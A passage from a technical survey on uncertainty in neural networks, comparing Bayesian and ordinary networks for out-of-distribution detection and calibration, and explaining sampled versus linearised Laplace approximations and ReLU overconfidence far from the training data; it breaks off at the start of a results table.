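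Raina and Schmah also trained a BNN on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared it with an ordinary network. Both networks started from weights learned on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of two detection scores for the BNN and of softmax entropy for the ordinary network.

| OOD dataset | BNN, mutual information | BNN, predictive entropy | Ordinary network, softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.790 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
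| CIFAR-100 | 0.784 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.608 | 0.934 | 0.925 |
| Textures | 0.564 | 0.969 | 0.959 |

On all four datasets, the BNN is slightly better than the ordinary network with predictive entropy but much worse with mutual information. The choice of score doesn't affect its ECE. When the same researchers used MNIST as the ID data, mutual information did almost as well as predictive entropy, so neither score is a safe default.

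Researchers often choose the prior variance or the width of the posterior by minimising NLL on held-out ID data. This favours calibration on familiar inputs, but no OOD input affects the choice. Suppose a narrow posterior has a validation NLL of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.85, while a wider one has an NLL of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.92. Tuning on NLL selects the narrow posterior. Compared with a badly calibrated method that has an AUROC of 0.90, the tuned method then seems to trade detection for calibration, although the wider posterior would have had the higher AUROC with an NLL only 0.01 worse.

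Tuning on ID data can improve detection. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability on both near-OOD and far-OOD data in all four standard benchmarks. The gain was tiny on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 (0.880 to 0.881) and larger on far-OOD data for ImageNet (0.852 to 0.876).

Tuning on OOD data has the opposite bias, favouring detection over calibration. Some early papers chose settings by their results on the OOD test data itself. OpenOOD v1.5 is fairer because it selects the settings with the best AUROC on separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data. A method tuned this way still has an advantage in AUROC over a BNN tuned on ID likelihood, so comparing their AUROC partly measures the difference in tuning.

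Training on OOD data can affect results even more. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for his detector and 0.883 for a deep ensemble. He trained part of the detector on 5,000 SVHN images and used the remaining SVHN test images as one of three OOD test sets. The two sets contain different images but the same classes, and OpenOOD v1.5 forbids that class overlap. The ensemble was trained only on CIFAR-10, so some of the gap probably comes from the extra data.

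Results vary somewhat with the random seed, which fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Over three runs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues found that the near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0025 for maximum softmax probability and 0.0185 for ODIN. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean, or 0.006 and 0.046 here. A gap of 0.02 between two methods could therefore be solid evidence or noise, depending on the methods. Ray trained most of his models with a single seed, so there is no way to tell whether a gap between those models is noise.

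Calibration errors in opposite directions cancel in the ECE if they fall into the same bin. Suppose half of a network's predictions have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.92, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.78. With ten equal bins, all the predictions fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

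The drawback of using more bins is that each bin holds fewer predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisier. For 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, a perfectly calibrated network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03, which produces an average gap between accuracy and confidence of about 0.024 by chance alone.

Ray and Srivastava list several measures that need no bins. One of them, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, sorts the predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of the differences between confidence and correctness. Its value is the largest running total divided by the number of predictions, which is 0.05 in the example above.

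### Do uncertainty scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than benchmark design, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels is right, whereas OOD detection means determining whether the input came from another source. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning what sets an aeroplane apart from both. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may classify it with high confidence.

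The theory of detection supports the distinction. If $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of ID and OOD inputs, the best possible score is the ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score flags more OOD inputs than the likelihood ratio does at the same false-alarm rate. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this ratio does not depend on the labels.

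Even a score based on the exact ID density can be suboptimal for detecting OOD inputs. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of OOD to ID density increases with $x$, so $x$ itself is an optimal score, with an AUROC of 0.921. A score based on the exact ID density has an AUROC of 0.855 because it also flags inputs far below 0, which are almost certainly ID.

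In the experiments, some ID inputs were uncertain because they were ambiguous. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks also made confident predictions on some OOD inputs, and the scores did little better than chance on images of striped textures.

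In the text experiment, the classifier was 96.3% accurate on Multi-NLI, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs, the detector also accepted over 95% of SNLI inputs and over 92% of QNLI inputs. The SNLI result is weaker evidence of poor detection than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and the classifier's confident answers may well have been right.

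The objection also applies to Bayesian methods. With more ID data, the posterior narrows and the sampled weights give increasingly similar predictions, even though OOD inputs are just as common. Li and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the MAP network's performance.

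This argument is convincing for maximum softmax probability, because the averaged prediction approaches the MAP prediction as the posterior narrows. It is less convincing for scores based on disagreement, because a narrower posterior harms detection only if the score also ranks the inputs less accurately. For example, a mutual information of 0.001 on every OOD input and 0.0001 on every ID input would still give perfect detection.

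Another reply is that every detector relies on some assumption about OOD data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that no method can learn OOD detection in general without assumptions that link ID and OOD data or restrict the possible detectors. The assumption behind uncertainty scores is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce uncertain predictions. The striped textures show that this can fail, but the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91 in most of the OpenOOD results above suggest that it often holds. So the objection seems right that uncertainty scores can't guarantee detection, but too strong if it means that they are useless.

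Paplhám and colleagues accept the distinction but draw a different conclusion, which is that OOD detection is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that mutual information estimates regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. If $p^*$ is the true distribution of labels for an input and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^*$ to the model's averaged prediction $\bar{p}$. A BNN does not know $p^*$, but averaging over its posterior gives

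$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, w)\,\|\,\bar{p}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] = H[\bar{p}] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(\cdot \mid x, w)]\big],$$

which is exactly the mutual information.

To measure regret directly, they used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, treating the spread of labels as $p^*$. They ranked the 14 methods by how well each identified regret, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking on near-OOD data and 0.04 with the ranking on far-OOD data. Noise between training runs probably doesn't explain this, because regret rankings from different seeds had a correlation of 0.93. However, the result depends on the loss and the data. Other losses gave correlations between 0.22 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10, and estimating ages from faces gave 0.64 and 0.47. Regret also concerns only ID images, so a method could estimate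 it well and still behave badly on unfamiliar images.

### Staying calibrated under shift

A model can also receive altered inputs that still belong to its known classes, such as a blurry photograph of a dog. Researchers can measure calibration directly on these inputs, and a model can be well calibrated on them without being able to detect the change.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is a large evaluation of this kind. It tests Bayesian methods and ensembles on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications. One task is to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs from new locations, and another is to predict star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. Alongside ECE, the paper reports a signed version that omits the absolute value, so the result is negative if a model is mostly overconfident and positive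 if it is mostly underconfident.

In the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that approximate the posterior around a single peak. Ensembles brought almost no benefit in the text tasks, which used a pretrained language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members ended up at the same peak because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

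The ranking of single methods also changed between tasks. Last-layer Laplace was the best-calibrated single-peak method on the wildlife photographs but was overconfident in the other image classification tasks. SWAG was the least confident method in both text tasks, and on the product reviews this made it underconfident, so lower confidence under shift does not necessarily mean better calibration.

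Calibration under shift can conflict with OOD detection. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" test that adds altered images from known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, to the ID test data. The detector should not flag these images. On ImageNet, adding them lowered the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability detector from 0.760 to 0.608, and the classifier's accuracy on the ID test data from 76.2% to 54.4%. A calibrated model must be less confident about the altered images, as with misclassified images in general, so this detector is more likely to flag them as OOD.

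## How do sampled and linearised Laplace approximations produce their uncertainty?

Sampled and linearised Laplace use the same Gaussian over weights, centred on the MAP estimate. Sampled Laplace runs weights drawn from this Gaussian through the original network, while linearised Laplace runs them through a linear approximation of the network around the MAP estimate. Although this adds a second approximation, it usually makes the predictions much better. The width of the Gaussian affects both the confidence on familiar inputs and how confidence ranks familiar inputs relative to unfamiliar ones.

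### A Gaussian around the MAP estimate

Let $L(w)$ be the loss that MAP training minimises, including weight decay, and let $\delta$ be the precision of the Gaussian prior, the inverse of its variance. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. The Laplace approximation replaces $L$ by its second-order Taylor expansion at $w_{\text{MAP}}$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the first-order term vanishes:

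$$L(w) \approx L(w_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} (w - w_{\text{MAP}})^\top A\, (w - w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

Here $A$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, at $w_{\text{MAP}}$. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian density up to a constant, which gives

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(w_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = A^{-1}.$$

With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

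Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) date the underlying method to 1774 in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. It appeals today partly because it needs only a trained network and the curvature of its loss, so a user can add it to a downloaded network. However, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) point out in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that large networks generally violate the conditions of the classical theory. They treat the approximation as a local description of uncertainty, not as an accurate picture of the whole posterior.

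### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Computing the exact Hessian of a network is rarely practical. Let $f(x, w)$ be the vector of $K$ logits and $J(x)$ its Jacobian at $w_{\text{MAP}}$, the matrix of derivatives of each logit with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ contributes two terms to the Hessian:

$$J(x_i)^\top \Lambda_i\, J(x_i) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\big)\, \nabla_w^2 f_k(x_i, w),$$

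where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\Lambda_i = \text{diag}(p) - p p^\top$. The second term contains the second derivatives of the network for every pair of weights. It can also make the Hessian negative in some directions, and a Gaussian can't have a negative variance.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first term:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^\top \Lambda_i\, J(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = (G + \delta I)^{-1}.$$

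$G$ has no negative curvature in any direction, and adding $\delta I$, the curvature of the weight-decay term, makes the sum invertible. Dropping the Hessian's second term is exact if the network predicts every training label with certainty, or if the logits are linear in the weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021) build on the linear case in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, arguing that using the GGN in effect replaces the network with a linear model.

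The variance of the Gaussian along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is $1/(\lambda_i + \delta)$. With $\delta = 1$, a direction with eigenvalue 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, set almost entirely by the data. A direction with eigenvalue 0 has a variance of 1, the prior variance. David (2025) notes in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* that deep networks have a wide range of eigenvalues, most of them close to zero.

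Fitting the training data well can widen the Gaussian further. In a two-class task with one logit, $\Lambda_i$ is $p(1-p)$, so a training example with a predicted probability of 0.999 has about 250 times less weight in $G$ than one with a probability of 0.5.

### Cheaper versions

Even for a small network with 270,000 weights, the GGN still has 73 billion entries. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) reviews the usual ways to shrink it.

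The diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and ignores correlations between weights. The Kronecker-factored approximation, KFAC, treats layers as independent and writes each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this replaces a block of 69 billion entries with two matrices of 262,144 entries each. Last-layer Laplace needs only the final layer's block.

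The choice of curvature matrix can affect OOD detection while barely changing the fit to in-distribution (ID) data. Daxberger and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST three times and used three other datasets as OOD data. KFAC and the full matrix had nearly the same test log-likelihood (−0.282 and −0.285), but the full matrix had an average AUROC of 0.876, against 0.836 for KFAC. They also found that the GGN tended to do better on ID measures, while the empirical Fisher, a related matrix built from the gradients of the loss at the true training labels, tended to do better on OOD detection.

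### Two ways to predict

Sampled Laplace, which David calls Euclidean Laplace, averages the real network's probabilities over weight settings drawn from the Gaussian. Linearised Laplace replaces $f$ by its first-order expansion in the weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w_{\text{MAP}}) + J(x)(w - w_{\text{MAP}}).$$

This function is linear in the weights but not in the input, so it can still draw complicated boundaries between classes. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the logits have the distribution

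$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x, w_{\text{MAP}}),\; J(x)\, \Sigma\, J(x)^\top\big).$$

The mean of the logits is the MAP network's output. Their variance depends on how sensitive they are to weights that the training data left uncertain. Suppose that a model has two weights and a single logit, that $\delta = 1$, and that all 100 training examples have Jacobian $(1, 0)$ and $\Lambda_i = 0.25$. Then $G + \delta I$ is diagonal with entries 26 and 1. A test input with Jacobian $(1, 0)$ has a logit variance of $1/26 \approx 0.04$. One with Jacobian $(0, 1)$ has a variance of 1, because its logit is sensitive only to the second weight, which the training examples did not constrain.

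The same model is also a Gaussian process. With a zero-mean prior on the weights, the covariance between the logits at two inputs is the kernel

$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{\delta}\, J(x)\, J(x')^\top,$$

so two inputs are similar if changes in the weights affect their logits in similar ways. For a single logit, the variance at a new input $x$ after training is

$$k(x, x) - k_x^\top \big(K + \Lambda^{-1}\big)^{-1} k_x,$$

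where $k_x$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, $K$ those among the training inputs, and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\Lambda_i$. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to training inputs similar to $x$. This form requires inverting a matrix whose size depends on the number of training examples instead of the number of weights. Immer and colleagues make it affordable by using only a subset of the training data.

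### From an uncertain logit to a probability

A classifier needs probabilities, so linearised Laplace must average the softmax over the Gaussian logits. One option is to sample logits, which is cheap because there are only $K$ of them. For two classes, there is also an approximate formula. If the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is

$$\int \text{sigmoid}(z)\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid m, v)\, dz \;\approx\; \text{sigmoid}\left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}} \right).$$

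The derivation replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, also called the probit function, scaled to match the sigmoid's slope at zero. The integral then has an exact solution. The variance pulls the probability towards 0.5, as *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) points out, but never past it, so the predicted class stays the same.

The multi-class version divides each logit's mean by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}$ before the softmax, where $v_k$ is that logit's variance. It ignores correlations between logits and can change the predicted class. For example, a logit with mean 4 and variance 16 shrinks to 1.48, which is below a logit with mean 3 and no variance.

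Daxberger and colleagues recommend this formula for last-layer Laplace because it takes hardly more computation than an ordinary prediction, though they found that sampling was sometimes better for OOD detection. The formula gives only the averaged prediction, so a user who wants to measure disagreement between weight settings needs either samples of the logits or the logits' variance.

### Why sampling underfits

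Immer and colleagues compared sampled and linearised Laplace predictions in 2021, using the same KFAC covariance for both and choosing the prior precision separately for each method on validation data. Their convolutional networks were small by current standards. They used SVHN as the OOD data for CIFAR-10 and MNIST for FashionMNIST, with predictive entropy as the detection score.

| Training data | Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
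|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MAP | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled, damped | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linearised | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian process | 81.01% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |
| FashionMNIST | MAP | 91.39% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| FashionMNIST | Sampled | 84.42% | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
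| FashionMNIST | Sampled, damped | 91.20% | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| FashionMNIST | Linearised | 92.25% | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |
| FashionMNIST | Gaussian process | 91.36% | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.918 |

On CIFAR-10, sampling reduced accuracy from 81% to 22%. The sampled model's NLL was 2.114, close to the 2.303 of a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. Its ECE was only 0.095 because its low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. On FashionMNIST, sampling had by far the worst ECE but detected OOD images much better than the well-calibrated MAP network.

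The damped version, from earlier work, adds the prior to each Kronecker factor separately. This narrows the Gaussian, which restores accuracy. Results for sampled Laplace can therefore depend heavily on how the implementation adds the prior.

The Gaussian process has a lower ECE and a lower AUROC than the linearised prediction on both datasets. Both methods describe the same linearised model, but the Gaussian process uses a full covariance based on 3,200 training examples. Changing the covariance approximation is therefore enough to produce an apparent trade-off between calibration and out-of-distribution detection, although recalibration might remove much of the difference in ECE.

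Linearisation does not always improve on the MAP network. On eight small tabular datasets, the linearised approximation always had a lower NLL than the sampled approximation, but it had a lower NLL than the MAP network on only three. On one of the other five, a set of handwritten digits, its NLL was 0.250, compared with 0.094 for the MAP network.

Immer and colleagues attribute the failure of sampling to using weights drawn for one model in another. The GGN is the exact curvature of the linearised model's loss at the MAP estimate, so weights drawn from the resulting Gaussian suit that model but are not guaranteed to suit the original network. In a one-dimensional example, the labels switch from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, and the logit is $5\tanh(wx + b)$. Sampling the true posterior with HMC gives only positive slopes $w$. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric around the MAP estimate and extends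 to negative slopes, for which the original network predicts the labels in reverse. The linearised model continues the trend around the MAP estimate and gives sensible predictions even for those samples.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the mismatch to particular directions in weight space. If $J(x_i)\,u = 0$ for every training input, moving the weights along $u$ doesn't change the linearised outputs on the training data. $G$ is zero along such a direction, so the Gaussian has the full prior variance there. A network with $d$ weights and $K$ outputs, trained on $n$ examples, has at least $d - nK$ independent directions of this kind when $d > nK$. Symmetries of the network can add more.

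Their simplest network has two weights, $f(x) = w_1\, \text{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Suppose that training ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and all training inputs are positive, so that $f(x) = x$. The linearised network is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = x + x(w_1 - 1) + x(w_2 - 1) = x(w_1 + w_2 - 1).$$

Raising $w_1$ and lowering $w_2$ by the same amount $t$ leaves the linearised output equal to $x$, but the real output becomes $(1 - t^2)x$ as long as $w_2$ stays positive. With $\delta = 1$, a step of one standard deviation in this direction means $t \approx 0.71$ and halves the real output. A step of two standard deviations makes $w_2$ negative and the real output zero, while a step of the same size in the opposite direction changes the real output to $-x$.

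The weights that give $f(x) = x$ lie on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$. The Gaussian spreads along the tangent to that curve, so its samples move off the curve as they get further from the mode. In a large network this happens in many directions at once, so nearly every sampled network fits the data poorly.

To test whether flat directions make sampled Laplace underfit, Roy and colleagues added training data to a network of fixed size, which leaves fewer such directions. Sampled Laplace then underfitted less. This agrees with their account but doesn't isolate the cause, since more data also narrows the Gaussian in the other directions. In their main experiments, all methods had the same prior precision. Accuracy on FashionMNIST was 9.8% for sampled and 86.2% for linearised Laplace. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.7% and 86.3%, and the AUROCs with SVHN as OOD data were 0.599 and 0.854.

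Their ECE values are harder to use. On MNIST, linearised Laplace had an average confidence of 0.968 and an accuracy of 0.926. Under the standard definition, the ECE could then be at most 0.11, but the reported value is 0.251.

### Why the last layer is different

The final layer of most classifiers computes the logits as $W\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector from the previous layer. If only $W$ is uncertain, the logits are linear in the uncertain weights, so the first-order expansion is the network itself. Its Jacobian consists of the features $\phi(x)$. The GGN also equals the exact Hessian, because the second derivatives of the logits, which it omits, are zero. As *Laplace Redux* notes, the linearised prediction is then exact for the given Gaussian. Sampled and linearised Laplace therefore give the same predictions, apart from sampling error or the error of the probit formula.

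Flat directions do not harm the fit here, because a change in $W$ that leaves the linearised training outputs the same also leaves the real ones the same. This is consistent with the finding of Daxberger and colleagues that applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer of an already trained network usually works better than applying it to all layers, because it underfits less. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) also describes last-layer approximations as competitive with all-layer ones.

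Last-layer Laplace ignores uncertainty about the features, so two inputs with the same features receive the same logit variance, however different they look. Raha and colleagues proved that restricting the Laplace approximation to any subset of the weights underestimates the average variance of the full linearised version. This happens because holding the other weights fixed treats them as known exactly, which can only reduce the variance of a Gaussian. However, the comparison assumes the same prior precision. Users normally tune the precision separately for the last layer, and a lower value can make up for some of the missing variance.

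### What happens when the Gaussian gets wider

In a two-class task, suppose that every ID input has a logit with mean 3 and variance 1, and every OOD input has one with mean 6 and variance 9. The network thus has a more extreme output on the OOD inputs but is also less certain of it. Accuracy on the ID inputs is 0.95. Multiplying all variances by a factor $s$ is the simplest way to model a wider or narrower Gaussian, and the probit formula then gives a confidence of

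$$\text{sigmoid}\left( \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s v / 8}} \right).$$

| Factor $s$ | ID confidence | OOD confidence | ECE | AUROC from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAP) | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.046 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.083 | 1 |

The OOD inputs have lower confidence than the ID inputs only if

$$\frac{6^2}{1 + 9\pi s/8} < \frac{3^2}{1 + \pi s/8},$$

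which holds when $s$ is greater than about 1.53. The lowest NLL on ID data is at $s \approx 0.1$, where the ID confidence is 0.95. A user who tunes $s$ on validation data would therefore get excellent calibration and an AUROC of 0, while a user who wants good detection would have to accept underconfidence on familiar inputs.

This conflict comes from using a single factor for two purposes. At $s = 4$, dividing the logit of each averaged probability by a temperature of 0.64 raises the ID confidence to 0.95 and the OOD confidence to only 0.92, so both measures are nearly perfect. The logit variance would also work as a detection score, with an AUROC of 1 at every positive $s$, because it is nine times as large for OOD inputs as for ID inputs. There would be no conflict if the OOD logits had a smaller mean than the ID logits. It therefore matters how the mean and variance grow with distance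 from the training data.

A wider Gaussian can also lower confidence on OOD inputs without ranking them better against ID inputs. Daxberger and colleagues compared a MAP network with two forms of last-layer Laplace, a default form and a robust form selected for robustness to altered data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, average confidence on OOD images was 76.1% for the MAP network, 69.0% for the default form and 55.7% for the robust form. The AUROCs were 0.921, 0.922 and 0.924, and these differences are within the noise. Confidence on ID images presumably fell as well, and the robust form was slightly worse calibrated on ID data.

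### Choosing the prior precision

In practice, users control the Gaussian's width through the prior precision $\delta$. The weight decay used in training already implies a value for $\delta$, but most users choose a new one afterwards and use it only for the Gaussian. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* calls this step uncertainty tuning because it changes the covariance but not the trained weights.

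One way is to pick the $\delta$ with the lowest NLL on held-out ID data, as Immer and colleagues did. Another is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. This needs no held-out data, and the Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{MAP}}) - \frac{\delta}{2} \lVert w_{\text{MAP}} \rVert^2 + \frac{d}{2} \log \delta - \frac{1}{2} \log \det (G + \delta I).$$

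With the trained weights and $G$ held fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\lVert w_{\text{MAP}} \rVert^2} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \delta}.$$

Each term in the sum is close to 1 for a direction that the data determine well and close to 0 for a flat one, so the sum roughly counts the well-determined directions. If there are 1,000 such directions and the weight vector has squared length 500, the best $\delta$ is about $1{,}000/500 = 2$.

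Neither method uses any OOD inputs. According to Daxberger and colleagues, earlier work found that tuning on validation data tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers. The proposed remedy was to choose the $\delta$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{validation}} \log \bar{p}(y \mid x) + \eta \sum_{\text{outliers}} H\big[\bar{p}(\cdot \mid x)\big],$$

where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much high entropy on a collection of outliers counts. This treats calibration and detection as competing goals and requires the user to choose a balance.

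The competition may be milder than the example with the factor $s$ suggests, because changing $\delta$ affects some variances more than others. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 changes the variance along a direction with eigenvalue 1,000 by less than 0.1%, but increases the variance along a flat direction tenfold. In the earlier model with two weights, the familiar input's logit variance would rise only from 0.038 to 0.040, while the unfamiliar input's would rise from 1 to 10. If a lower $\delta$ raised the OOD variance in the table from 9 to 36 and left the ID variance at 1, OOD confidence would fall from 0.944 to 0.824 and ID confidence would stay at 0.927. The logits of real ID test inputs also depend somewhat on the flat directions, so ID confidence would fall too, though probably by less.

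Only the linearised model has this advantage. In sampled Laplace, extra variance along the flat directions also damages predictions on the training data, as in the ReLU example. On CIFAR-10, Roy and colleagues needed a high prior precision to get meaningful predictions from sampled Laplace, and they note that a high precision shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

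## How uncertain is each approximation far from the training data?

The confidence of an ordinary ReLU network approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data. Linearised Laplace keeps the limit below 1 in two-class problems, but the limit can still be high, and confidence can keep rising with distance. Confidence falls to an even split between the classes only if the variance grows faster with distance than it does under linearised Laplace. These results describe inputs infinitely far from the training data, and the evidence suggests they matter little for most image benchmarks.

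### Why ReLU networks grow more confident with distance

A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows what happens when an input is multiplied by an ever larger number. The scaled input moves along a ray from the origin and eventually enters a region that it never leaves, in which the network is linear. There, the logit of class $k$ at distance $d$ is $a_k d + b_k$, so the gaps between logits with different slopes grow without bound. If three classes have logits $2d$, $d$ and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at $d = 1$ and 0.99 at $d = 5$.

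Hein and colleagues prove that as an input moves farther away in almost any direction, the network's confidence in some class tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which they consider almost certain for a trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because the logits still grow without bound after being divided by $T$. Networks built from radial basis functions instead give the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, because each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point and all the units' outputs approach zero.

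### What a Gaussian over the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that uncertainty about the weights can keep confidence from reaching 1. Their theorem covers two-class ReLU networks with at least as many weights as input dimensions. It assumes a Gaussian over the weights and uses the linearised prediction with the probit formula. The Gaussian doesn't have to approximate the posterior well.

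The idea of the proof is that the weights determine the slope of the logit in the final region, so uncertain weights make the slope uncertain. If the slope has mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean logit at distance $d$ is $ad + b$, and its variance is $s^2 d^2$ plus terms that grow more slowly. The probit formula then gives

$$\text{sigmoid}\left( \frac{|ad + b|}{\sqrt{1 + \pi (s^2 d^2 + \dots)/8}} \right) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{sigmoid}\left( \frac{|a|}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}} \right) \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

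The mean and the standard deviation both grow linearly with distance, so the distance cancels in their ratio. The limit depends only on how large the slope is compared with its uncertainty.

The theorem itself gives a bound that holds for every direction:

$$\lim_{d \to \infty} \text{confidence} \;\le\; \text{sigmoid}\left( \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{s_{\min}(J_u)\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}} \right).$$

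Here $u$ is the vector of slopes with respect to the input, $J_u$ contains the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the weights, $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value, and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. The bound can be very loose. For example, if $\lVert u \rVert = s_{\min}(J_u) = 1$, the prior precision is 1 and the largest curvature is 1,000, then the smallest variance is about 0.001 and the bound differs from 1 by only about $10^{-22}$.

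Suppose that the logit at distance $d$ has mean $2d$ and variance $4d^2$. The MAP confidence is 0.88 at $d = 1$ and nearly 1 at $d = 10$. The linearised confidence rises from 0.78 at $d = 1$ to 0.83 at $d = 10$, towards a limit of about 0.83, so it does not return to 0.5 far from the data. The Gaussian lowers the confidence but leaves the inputs in the same order. If all ID inputs lie at $d = 1$ and all OOD inputs at $d = 10$, both models are more confident on the OOD inputs, and the AUROC of maximum softmax probability is 0 for both.

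Kristiadi and colleagues prove that if the network has no bias terms, confidence always increases towards its limit throughout the final region. With bias terms, confidence can also approach the limit from above.

Scores based on disagreement do better in this example. The logit variance is 100 times as large at $d = 10$ as at $d = 1$, and mutual information rises from about 0.18 to 0.40, so either score gives an AUROC of 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs well, but the growing variance behind it can still help.

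Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights. They also show that a larger prior variance lowers confidence at every input, including those similar to the training data. They therefore choose the prior variance using the penalty described earlier for confidence on outliers, with uniform noise as the outliers.

The two-class experiments used noise images multiplied by 100 as OOD inputs. The AUROC was between 0.002 and 0.505 for the MAP network and between 0.936 and 0.998 for last-layer Laplace. The experiments with more classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, used noise multiplied by 2,000 as well as ordinary OOD datasets. The last column of the table gives results for an all-layer KFAC Laplace approximation that averages the predictions of 20 sampled networks.

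| Training data | OOD data | MAP | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace, sampled |
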